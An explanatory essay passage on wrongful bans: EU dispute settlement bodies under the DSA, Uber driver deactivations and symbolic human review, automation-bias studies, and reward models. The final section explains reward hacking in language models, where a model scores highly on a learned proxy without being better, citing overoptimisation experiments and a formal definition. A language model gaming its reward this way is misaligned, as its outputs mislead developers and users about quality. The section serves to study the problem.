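The platforms determined which of the 5,000 bans anyone could review, so the 150 that were reviewed are not a random sample. The Appeals Centre overturned about 52 of them. The overturn rate for all 5,000 could be anywhere from 1%, if the Centre would have upheld all the rest, to 98%, if it would have overturned them.

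The true figure could be above or below 35%. A platform has more reason to look for a post when it expects to win, so the bans it didn't document may be wrong more often than the ones it did. But many undocumented bans may involve networks of fake accounts, where the evidence is strong but hard to hand over. Even a reliable rate for all 5,000 disputes would not apply to everyone the platforms banned, because people who go to an outside body are not typical of banned users.

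Platforms could make the figure much more useful by sending the complete file for a few hundred disputes that the Appeals Centre picks at random. This would cost far less than documenting every case, although users whose disputes weren't picked would still be owed a review.

### Rulings that platforms can ignore

In an ordinary civil court, a defendant who fails to turn up usually loses, and the claimant can enforce the judgment. A platform that sends nothing to a dispute settlement body also loses, but it can leave the account closed. Looking for the file takes staff time, while ignoring the request costs the platform little beyond the fee.

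The DSA tries to fill this gap by requiring platforms to engage with the process in good faith, a term it does not define. The duty must involve more than paying the fee, or it would have no effect. On a reasonable reading, a platform has to answer the body, send the information it holds, consider the ruling seriously and explain any refusal to follow it. The platform can still disagree with the ruling, and it may decline a dispute that another body has already settled on the same grounds. Appeals Centre Europe also considers supplying the disputed content to be part of good faith.

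User Rights, a certified body in Berlin, asks platforms what they did after each case. Eder and colleagues report that in 2025 the final outcome matched User Rights' recommendation in 64.9% of cases overall, nearly 90% at TikTok and about 13% at Meta. Two of the five authors work for User Rights and the others for Tremau, which sells moderation software and advice, so all of them have an interest in the system's growth.

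Those percentages include cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, so nothing had to change. Complainants got what they wanted 69% of the time at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and under 7% at Meta.

TikTok's results show that a very large platform can follow most of these rulings. Meta might reply that its cases are different, and that it has little reason to follow a ruling made without the evidence. Across platforms, when User Rights expected to receive the content of a restricted post, it had to decide without the necessary content 66% of the time, and it ruled for the user in nearly all of those cases. Low compliance with these default decisions is therefore less damning than low compliance with reasoned ones, but this is a weak defence for a platform that could have sent the evidence.

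The process can also help before anyone issues a ruling. User Rights first sends the user's explanation to the platform, which can then reverse its decision, and 35.8% of User Rights's completed cases ended this way. The share ranged from about 2% at one platform to more than half at another. Meta also seems to have reversed some bans after reporters called its press office, but anyone in the EU can file a dispute without having to interest a journalist.

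When platforms do supply the evidence, the procedure works as intended. A TikTok user in Romania lost an account over alleged hate speech and disputed the ban in March 2025. TikTok sent the post to the Appeals Centre in May. The Appeals Centre found that the post did not degrade anyone from a protected group, and TikTok carried out the decision. In another case, TikTok sent a post that praised throwing a brick into someone's flat, and the Appeals Centre upheld the ban.

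Making default decisions binding would give platforms a strong reason to find their files. But offenders would also get their accounts back whenever a platform missed the deadline, and the Appeals Centre upheld about two-thirds of the bans it could review. A safer rule might require the platform to let the user download their data and contacts after a default decision, and to restore the account only if a reviewer had seen no sign of danger.

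Publicity is the other source of pressure. Article 24 requires platforms to publish the number of disputes, their outcomes, the median time to resolve them and the share of decisions they carried out. Article 35 lists following these rulings as one way a very large platform can reduce the risks it creates. But Trujillo and colleagues found problems with consistency and completeness in other parts of the reports that each of eight large platforms published for the second half of 2025. Regulators would do well to check the platforms' figures against those of the dispute settlement bodies.

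### The accusations that outside reviewers exclude

In its report for the year to March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe excluded disputes about CSAM and hacked accounts, two of the most common explanations people give for a wrongful ban. Ryan and many of those who wrote to the Oversight Board had faced accusations of child exploitation.

Excluding CSAM is reasonable because possessing or sending such images is generally a crime, so a platform can't simply email one to an outside reviewer. Sending an innocent family photograph is lawful, but the reviewer would have to see the picture to decide whether it is innocent. National hotlines that already have legal authority to assess suspected abuse images could help by telling the dispute settlement body whether the picture was illegal, without passing it on.

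That wouldn't be necessary in every case. Some accusations of child exploitation rest on a comment, a Minecraft screenshot or a picture of two adults in bikinis, which a reviewer could lawfully see. The Appeals Centre may have begun to accept some of these disputes. Irish Legal News reported in November 2026 that 59% of eligible disputes from Ireland concerned account bans, 29% child exploitation and abuse, and 28% fraud. These figures add up to more than 100%, so some disputes must fall into more than one category, perhaps including bans over alleged exploitation.

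Hacked accounts raise a different difficulty, because comparing a post with the platform's rules can't settle who made it. Hungary's dispute settlement body also turned away people whose accounts were suspended after a hack, because it found no separate decision for them to challenge under Article 21. This seems too narrow, since the platform decided to suspend the account and the owner is disputing that decision. But a body that accepted such cases would need login records, and platforms rarely send it even the offending post.

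### Privacy, cost and abuse

In October 2025 the Appeals Centre complained that YouTube had sent it no content and that it could decide only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. A YouTube spokesperson answered that the Appeals Centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to receive users' data, Black Belt News Network reported. The privacy concern is legitimate, because an account file can contain other people's messages, and someone who disputes a stranger's post is asking the platform to share data about a person who never agreed to a review.

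The two sides have since signed a data-sharing agreement, which should have resolved the objection, and YouTube has sent its first material. But Appeals Centre Europe received two of the more than 850 pieces of content it requested from Google between October 2025 and September 2026. Some of those requests may predate the agreement.

Platforms can point out that they generally pay for disputes whether they win or lose. The sums must be small so far, because few people use the system. But if users took 1% of the 115 million refused complaints to an outside body, and each case cost €100, platforms would owe about €115 million. A platform can reduce that bill by correcting its mistakes during the internal complaint, but it can't avoid it entirely, because people it was right to ban can also file disputes.

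Filing is free, so offenders risk little by disputing a ban. A spammer could dispute thousands of bans and might learn from the rulings which signals to avoid. User Rights found 4,281 of the 8,749 cases it received inadmissible. Only about half of those were outside the scope of Article 21, and Eder and colleagues attribute these out-of-scope cases to uncertainty about the article's limits, not to abuse. The DSA has some protection against bad-faith users. After a warning, platforms must stop processing internal complaints from people who frequently file manifestly unfounded ones, and a user who manifestly acted in bad faith may have to reimburse the platform's costs.

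Dispute settlement bodies depend on a steady supply of cases, and users can choose between them, so a body that often rules for users may attract more cases and earn more fees. The DSA forbids linking reviewers' pay to the outcome, but the organisation itself still has an interest in ruling for users. The best safeguard is to publish reasoned decisions, as User Rights does in anonymised form. Outsiders can then check whether the rulings follow from the evidence, though they can't do this for default decisions.

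### What the Commission has enforced

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta on 30 April 2024 (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain their appeals or support them with evidence (Slaughter and May, *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*). Commission officials said they had "hundreds of complaints" about Meta's platforms, and that people whose Facebook page Meta had blocked had great difficulty appealing (heise online, *EU Commission Accuses Meta of Insufficient Complaint Reporting Systems*). Meta denied breaking the law (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *EU Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*).

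This part of the case ended without a fine. According to the European Commission's *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, the Commission made a set of promises from Meta legally binding on 30 November 2026 and gave the company four months to carry them out. By the end of March 2027, users who appeal should be able to write an explanation in a text box and attach up to three files.

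It is unclear whether every banned user will get this form. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) describes it as a way to challenge the removal or demotion of a post. In *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*, Ströbele Romero (2026) says it covers moderation decisions in general, and doubts that a text box and an attachment will be enough to overturn a questionable ban.

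The form should help people who can prove something specific, such as a shop owner with registration papers or a parent with a doctor's letter. It does much less for someone like Soza Martínez, who can fill in a text box but doesn't know which accusation to answer. Mark sent Google an explanation and a police report, and neither changed its decision. The Oversight Board's principles paired written explanations with detailed reasons.

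Martha Dimitratou, who runs Repro Uncensored, wants Meta to say who will examine the attached evidence and what part automation will play. Her group documented more than 700 reports across Europe in 2026, over 360 of them in EU countries, and she says account holders' attempts to get redress under the DSA largely failed. Netzpolitik.org, the German news site that published Ströbele Romero's articles, had earlier asked Meta whether a person always oversees an appeal, but Meta did not answer.

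The Commission told the site that closing this part of the case does not mean it has found Meta's reporting system compliant, and that it could open new proceedings. As of early December 2026, it has none open on Meta's content moderation or complaint routes. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X, for misleading blue checkmarks and other transparency failures, not for the handling of appeals (Pingen, 2026, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*).

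In November 2026, platforms, dispute settlement bodies, national regulators and the Commission were still discussing the refusal to send evidence to outside bodies, as part of talks on best practice. That month, Appeals Centre Europe reported some improvement in what Meta shares about bans. Participants in the talks could agree on what a platform should send when no single post caused a ban, such as the list of strikes with the post behind each one, or a summary of the suspicious logins. They would also have to settle how much of that a platform could safely show a spammer.

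Dimitratou is asking the Commission for a firm deadline for lifting wrongful bans, though the talks may not produce one. Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average to reach a decision in the year to March 2026, and the DSA sets no deadline for platforms to act on its decisions.

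## Driver deactivations and whether human review corrects the machine

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that Uber broke EU data protection law when it closed three drivers' accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff reviewed each case before closing an account. The court found too little evidence that this review was "much more than a purely symbolic act", as Biber reports in *Between Humans and Machines* (2024).

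### What Uber's reviewers did

Uber's software applied dozens of rules to drivers' data and passed possible frauds to a risk team, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. Repeatedly cancelling rides within a short time was one sign of what Uber called "cancellation fraud". A driver might do that to collect cancellation fees, or because several passengers in a row failed to turn up.

The drivers relied on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. The article generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone, with exceptions such as when the person has consented or a contract makes the decision necessary. Even then, the company must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision (Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021,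 *The Ola & Uber judgments*).

The drivers lost their income from the app, Uber ended their contracts, and an accusation of fraud could endanger their taxi licences. Uber had also emailed one of them to say it might notify the police, according to Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023). Worker Info Exchange, which helps workers obtain their data, brought the cases on the drivers' behalf.

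The dispute was over the word "solely". Uber required two members of the risk team to agree before it deactivated a driver, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. A lower court accepted this account in 2021 because the drivers had not contested it, and Dutch civil courts treat an uncontested statement as proven. On appeal, the court looked more closely and found several reasons for doubt:

- Uber's own privacy statement described the deactivation of users identified as fraudulent as an automated decision.
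- Uber's messages to the three drivers did not mention any specific conduct.
- The risk team worked in Kraków and had no contact with the three drivers.
- Uber did not make clear what qualifications or knowledge the reviewers had.

WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the court also had no examples of the team speaking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account permanently. A fourth driver lost the case because Uber had interviewed the driver before deactivation, which made real human involvement plausible.

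Uber held the records of its reviewers' work but did not show the court that they had studied the other three files carefully, though they may have done so. The court did not decide whether any of the drivers had committed fraud, so the ruling doesn't establish that the bans were false positives. Worker Info Exchange calls the drivers innocent.

It also does not show a Goodhart failure. Uber argued that explaining its fraud checks would help people get around them, but that concern about future gaming is not evidence that gaming had already made the signals less accurate.

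A separate ruling the same day concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company. According to WageIndicator, that case was about access to data, including the "fraud probability score" that Ola assigned to drivers, not closed accounts. In both companies' cases, the court rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding all information about automated decisions. Drivers were entitled to know which factors the software considered and roughly how much each counted.

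In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a commentary on the rulings, Metikoš (2023) criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A driver whose case gets a real human review could then have less right to an explanation of the software than a driver whose case gets no such review, even if the software's score largely decided the outcome. He prefers the approach of Austria's data protection authority, which has ordered an explanation of a decision that was only partly automated.

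Goodhart's law can apply to a legal test that depends on human involvement. If regulators only check that a person approved each ban, companies can comply by paying people to approve them. The Amsterdam court avoided this by asking what the reviewers had contributed. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice took a similar approach to credit scores, ruling that a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A fraud score that reviewers nearly always follow might also count as an automated decision.

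### The fine of 2026

Uber did not explain its decisions to the drivers straight away after they won. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands*, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber in October 2023 to pay €584,000 for failing to give two drivers the required information, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. Uber again cited trade secrets and said that human teams had reviewed the decisions.

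In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over driver suspensions and deactivations. The case began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers in France. The authority found no human intervention in temporary suspensions for suspected fraud, or in temporary and permanent deactivations for low customer ratings, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026).

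Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the signals of fraud included taking unnecessary detours and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Software can measure a detour, but whether it was necessary may depend on a closed road or a passenger's request. A driver's intention is even harder to observe.

Uber plans to appeal. It says that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also calls the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe over low ratings in 2021. That number covers only low ratings in a single year, but the case covers 2018 to 2022 and also includes suspected fraud.

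A driver stops earning as soon as a suspension begins, so even a brief one is costly. A service that suspends drivers before reviewing their cases therefore needs to review quickly or pay them for the lost time.

### Pa Edrissa Manjang's face checks

Pa Edrissa Manjang, a black courier in Oxfordshire, lost access to Uber Eats in 2021 after the company reported "continued mismatches" in the selfies he took to prove his identity. The app did not regularly ask for selfies when he started in November 2019, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. The checks used software from Microsoft, which has admitted that its facial recognition works less well for people from ethnic minorities.

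Uber said its checks included "robust human review". Manjang alleged that no people had been involved in checking him, according to Biometric Update's *Uber Eats settles driver's biometric ID verification discrimination case*. Uber also said that automated face verification was not why he had lost his account, theHRDIRECTOR reported. This denial is hard to reconcile with the reason Uber had given him, unless Uber meant that a person had made the final decision.

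Manjang brought his claims in October 2021. Uber tried to have them thrown out, and the two sides settled in March 2024 while the case was still at a preliminary stage. Britain's equality regulator, the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), had helped pay for the case. Uber Eats had restored his access by then but never fully explained how it reached that decision, according to the EHRC's *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Manjang received a payout, but Uber admitted no liability, according to the regulator's slides for the Discrimination Law Association. No court decided whether the software had discriminated against him or whether anyone had looked at his photographs.

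Waiting for several mismatches protects couriers from a single bad photograph, but it can magnify a difference in error rates between groups. Suppose a service checks every courier 100 times and removes anyone with three or more mismatches, and that errors are independent. If the software wrongly rejects members of one group 0.5% of the time, about 1.4% of them lose their accounts. If it wrongly rejects members of another group 2.5% of the time, about 46% of them lose their accounts. The second group's error rate per check is five times as high, but its removal rate is more than 30 times as high.

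Having a person compare the photographs might not fully solve this. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014), White, Kemp and colleagues found that Australian passport officers in a test accepted 14% of photographs that showed someone other than the person in front of them. A reviewer could do better by using different evidence, such as a video call in which the courier shows an identity document.

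### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a platform worker's account. The worker doesn't first have to prove that the decision was fully automated. The directive covers self-employed people as well as employees, and *A window of opportunity at risk*, an article on Germany's plans, puts the number of people it aims to protect at more than 28 million.

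If an automated system took or supported the decision, the platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker can also ask for an explanation from a contact person and request a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer adequate compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, which may mean changing the software or switching it off.

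These rules close the gap that Metikoš describes, at least for platform workers, because the right to reasons also covers decisions that software only supported. They also partly address symbolic review by requiring that the people who oversee the systems have the competence, training and authority to override them, and by barring platforms from punishing anyone who does. But the Directive sets no minimum time for each case, so a qualified person could still approve hundreds of suspensions a day.

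It would not have banned the kind of check that Manjang failed. Platforms may compare a selfie with the worker's own stored photograph if this is otherwise lawful, though they may not identify workers by searching a database of faces.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. Parekh and Bell, in *EU Platform Work Directive*, were unsure how governments would do so. Hungary had taken no steps when CMS published *From gig to guarantee*. Ireland had started work on legislation, according to Arthur Cox's *A practical roadmap for employer compliance with the EU Platform Work Directive*, and Germany was still debating its approach. These accounts all predate the deadline, so they don't show which countries met it.

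A directive normally binds governments, not private companies, so until a country passes a law implementing the Directive, drivers there generally can't rely on it against Uber in court. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies directly.

### Do people notice when software is wrong?

Requiring a human decision helps only if the people making it recognise some of the software's mistakes. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) reviewed 41 such policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. Green argues that these policies can be worse than useless, because a nominal human check makes a faulty system look safe and lets the organisation behind it avoid responsibility. He would require a government agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its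 planned oversight works, before seeking public approval.

Much of the evidence on human review concerns automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when they should question it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit, some with help from a computer that was usually right. Students with the computer noticed 59% of the events it failed to point out, while students working alone noticed 97% of them. Some students with the computer also followed its wrong instructions even though the instruments contradicted them.

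Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, both the least and the most experienced radiologists were correct about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

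Language models can have the same influence. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Their diagnoses scored 73%, compared with 85% for the doctors who got unaltered advice. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI and knew about its limits. Biber notes that the EU's draft AI Act required people overseeing high-risk systems to be aware of automation bias, but this experiment suggests that awareness does not fully protect them.

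*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) studied text labeling, a task closer to content moderation. It collected more than 7,000 labels from 410 people on questions with more than one reasonable answer. People who saw a language model's suggestions were no faster, but they felt more confident and often adopted the suggestions, which changed the overall pattern of answers. The model scored higher when it was graded against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. A company that shows reviewers the software's verdict and then counts how often they agree will overestimate the software's accuracy in the same way.

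In three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) found that people were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. They may still defer too much to both, which would make a second reviewer who can see a colleague's verdict a weak safeguard too.

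De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied real decisions at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. A technical fault had made the software show staff some wrong risk scores. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, although they didn't know about the fault and sometimes needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They had information about the family from the call and official records, so they could notice when a score didn't fit.

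None of these studies measured reviews of closed accounts, and how often people caught errors varied widely from study to study. They do show that a reviewer's working conditions matter at least as much as having a reviewer at all.

### What a useful review requires

Suppose Uber's software flags 1,000 drivers, of whom 900 are frauds and 100 are innocent.

| Review | Innocent drivers deactivated | Frauds deactivated | Precision |
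|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 90% |
| One person who approves 95% of flags without reading the files | 95 | 855 | 90% |
| One person who clears 80% of the innocent and 5% of the frauds | 20 | 855 | 98% |
| Two such people who judge independently and must both agree to deactivate | 4 | 812 | 99.5% |

The reviewer in the second row overrules the software 50 times without improving accuracy. The careful reviewer in the third row lets through the same number of frauds but saves 75 more innocent drivers. Adding a second careful reviewer saves another 16 but lets 43 more frauds through. If the second reviewer copies the first, the result is the same as in the third row, so Uber's rule that two people must agree gives little assurance unless they work separately.

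When reviewers approve most of the software's deactivations, the reviews may be symbolic or the software may make few mistakes. A company can test its reviewers by mixing in files of drivers already known to be innocent and counting how many the reviewers clear.

Reviewers need enough time to read a file. *Content Moderation Futures* (Blackwell, 2025) reports that commercial content moderators commonly review hundreds of items a day and have to decide within seconds. At 400 items in an eight-hour shift, a moderator has 72 seconds for each, which may be enough for an insulting comment but not for a driver's trip history and explanation. In the experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), people with more time were better at moving away from an AI system's wrong answer.

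Giving reviewers more time helps little unless they also have more evidence. If a reviewer sees only the cancellations that triggered the flag, an honest driver and a fraud with the same record look identical. The driver's messages to passengers could tell them apart, and so could a conversation with the driver. Such a conversation distinguished the fourth driver's case in Amsterdam. Google's reviewers had the opposite problem with the fathers' photographs, because the best evidence was on systems that Google could not see.

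Reviewers should also form their own opinion before they see the software's score. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice, using 199 participants who chose healthier ingredients for meals. These methods reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the advice did, but participants liked them less. Hiding the score is harder in a ban review because the reviewer knows that the software flagged every account in the queue. A service can weaken that clue by mixing in accounts that were not flagged.

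Finally, disagreeing with the software must not be harder for the reviewer than agreeing. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct any error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A reviewer who can approve a ban with one click but must write a report to lift it has the same incentive to agree. Metikoš notes that under European guidelines on Article 22, the reviewer must have both the competence and the authority to change the decision. Reviewers have little real authority if a manager judges them by speed or by how often they agree with the software.

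### Whether appeals make a ban seem fair

In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, Kristen Vaccaro, Christian Sandvig and Karrie Karahalios (2020) describe a large online experiment testing whether a chance to appeal improves how people feel about automated moderation. People contested decisions to suspend Facebook accounts. The researchers compared several forms of appeal with no appeal, and asked participants how fair, accountable and trustworthy the decision-making was and how much control they felt they had.

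No form of appeal improved any of these ratings over having no appeal. In their written appeals, people objected to the particular decision, but also to Facebook's moderation goals, its use of automation and its inconsistent enforcement. A reviewer who can only uphold or lift the suspension can't answer the last three objections, which may explain why the appeals didn't improve the ratings.

The experiment can't show whether any of the designs corrected more mistakes, because it only measured what people thought of the process. An appeal that restores every innocent person's account could still seem unfair to people who distrust Facebook, while a polite reviewer who always upholds the ban might get better ratings. A company that chose its appeal process by user satisfaction could end up with the polite reviewer. The experiment also could have missed an improvement too small for it to measure.

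For someone like Manjang, getting the account back matters more than thinking well of the procedure. But how people see the procedure also affects accuracy, because those who think an appeal is pointless may never file one.

### The case for automated review

If software judges cases better than people do, asking a person to approve its decisions can make them worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people and AI working together did worse than the better of the two working alone. Together they tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, apparently because people overruled it when it was right. Working together also led to worse results on decision tasks, the type closest to reviewing a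 ban.

Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, reviewed 136 studies from medicine and psychology and found that mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average than expert judgment. One advantage of a formula is that it always produces the same result from the same facts, while two reviewers may disagree about the same driver.

Consistency also makes it easier to fix errors in bulk, as X and Discord did. But a rule that treats every detour around a closed bridge as fraud wrongs every driver who takes one until engineers notice, while at least some human reviewers would probably have heard that the bridge was closed.

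Speed may be the strongest argument for automated review of appeals when people depend on an account for their income. If software clears a driver in five minutes, the driver loses one trip instead of the half a month's pay lost during a two-week wait for a written reply. But the instant rejections that users of Meta and X describe don't help an innocent person.

Human review is expensive but feasible. Users in the EU contested 165 million platform decisions in two years. At five minutes each, reviewing them would take 13.75 million hours, or about 4,000 people working full time for two years at 1,700 hours a year. At 15 minutes each, it would take about 12,000 people. The platforms would share that expense, and most of the disputes concern single posts or listings, so reserving the longer reviews for closed accounts would cost much less than giving every dispute 15 minutes.

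The evidence that software beats people at judging appeals is weaker than the evidence that it beats them at prediction in general. Appeals are an unusual set of cases because they include many that the software got wrong. Rescoring the same data with the same software will repeat those mistakes, so an automated review needs new evidence or a model that makes different errors. Meta says its language models make fewer errors than its human reviewers, but it has not said how well the models do on appeals against disabled accounts.

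Fraudulent drivers would also adapt to an automated reviewer. If it learned to accept appeals that mention a closed road, they would start mentioning closed roads. This trick can also fool human reviewers, but they may remember seeing the same story that morning.

A platform could let software restore accounts when the records clearly support the user, and require a person with the full file to decide whether to keep an account closed. Innocent drivers with simple cases would get back to work quickly, and reviewers would have more time for the other cases. Some fraudulent users would also get back in, so the platform might limit how much a restored account can earn or withdraw at first. The Platform Work Directive seems to allow this, since it requires people to make the decisions to restrict, suspend or close an account. On social media, the DSA would still require qualified staff to supervise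 software's decisions to grant complaints.

A platform could test whether human review corrects the software's mistakes by having the software, a person who can see its score and a person who can't each judge the same random sample of appeals. Investigators could then interview the drivers and check the trip records to establish, as far as possible, who had committed fraud. If the person who saw the score was no more accurate than the software, the platform would know before a court did that its human review was symbolic.

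## AI systems trained on imperfect rewards, compared with suspension systems

Companies that train language models also use a learned score in place of something they can't measure directly. Nobody has a formula for a good answer, and paying people to judge every answer a model produces in training would cost too much. Developers therefore train a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's judgements, and use its scores to train the language model. Reward hacking happens when the language model gets a high score in a way its designers did not intend.

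### How a reward model works

People look at two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The reward model gives each answer a number, and training adjusts the model until the gaps between its numbers fit the choices people made. The usual formula is

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%.

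Developers can use the finished reward model in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and software keeps the one with the highest score, leaving the language model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, software adjusts the language model over many rounds so that it produces high-scoring answers more often. With either method, an answer can score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and generating more answers or training for longer finds more of both kinds.

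### The gold-standard experiment of 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI measured how much harm comes from optimising against an imperfect reward. Collecting enough human judgements would have been very expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and treated its preferences as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of them to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

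They also needed a measure of how far optimisation had moved the system from where it started. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = average of log(new probability ÷ original probability), taken over the new system's answers

If the new system is twice as likely as the original to give each of its answers, the KL divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence and found that these formulas fitted the gold scores:

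- best-of-n sampling: gold score = d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

The score starts at zero. α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the proxy's mistakes reduce them. Both depend on the proxy's size and training data.

Suppose, for illustration, that α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling, and that the proxy's score is 1.2 × d. The score is proportional to d here because it grew roughly that way in the experiment.

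| Answers to choose from | KL | d | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 2.28 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at about 150 answers, where d is 2. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a lower gold score than choosing from ten, although the proxy's score is more than two and a half times as high. Reinforcement learning follows a similar curve. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, the gold score peaks when d is about 2.7, and when d reaches 7.4 the system is no better than when it started.

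One of the experiment's prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From ten answers, the smaller proxy picked "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. From 100 answers, it picked one about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Results for a single question are noisy, though, and from 30,000 answers the proxy picked one about a pothole, which the gold model scored higher than the sponge.

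The average curve has better support, because Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data both reduced the damage. But the experiment used a gold model in place of human judges, so it leaves out cases where the human judges are mistaken.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, because bell-shaped random noise in the proxy would slow the rise in the gold score but not reverse it.

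Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, later found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model to study how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the achievable gain grows with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 therefore raises the maximum gain by only about 40%. Their measurements fitted the theory well, although for the smallest proxy a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

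### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They call a rule for behaviour a policy, and write J for the total reward that a policy can expect. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

The proxy reward ranks the worse policy higher. In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth one point to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores one and cleaning the other two rooms scores zero, though the owner would prefer the two rooms. If the proxy counts the attic and the bedroom, it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

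The second proxy becomes hackable too if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic half the time earns half a point on the proxy and half a point of true reward. Cleaning only the kitchen earns nothing on the proxy but a full point of true reward. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy that doesn't score all policies equally is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does.

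The same definition applies to a company that measures child safety by the number of accounts it removes. Suppose one policy removes 900 offenders and 100 innocent people, and another removes 950 offenders and 1,050 innocent people. The second scores higher because it removes 2,000 accounts rather than 1,000. Anyone who thinks catching 50 more offenders isn't worth banning 950 more innocent people would prefer the first, so by their values the count is hackable.

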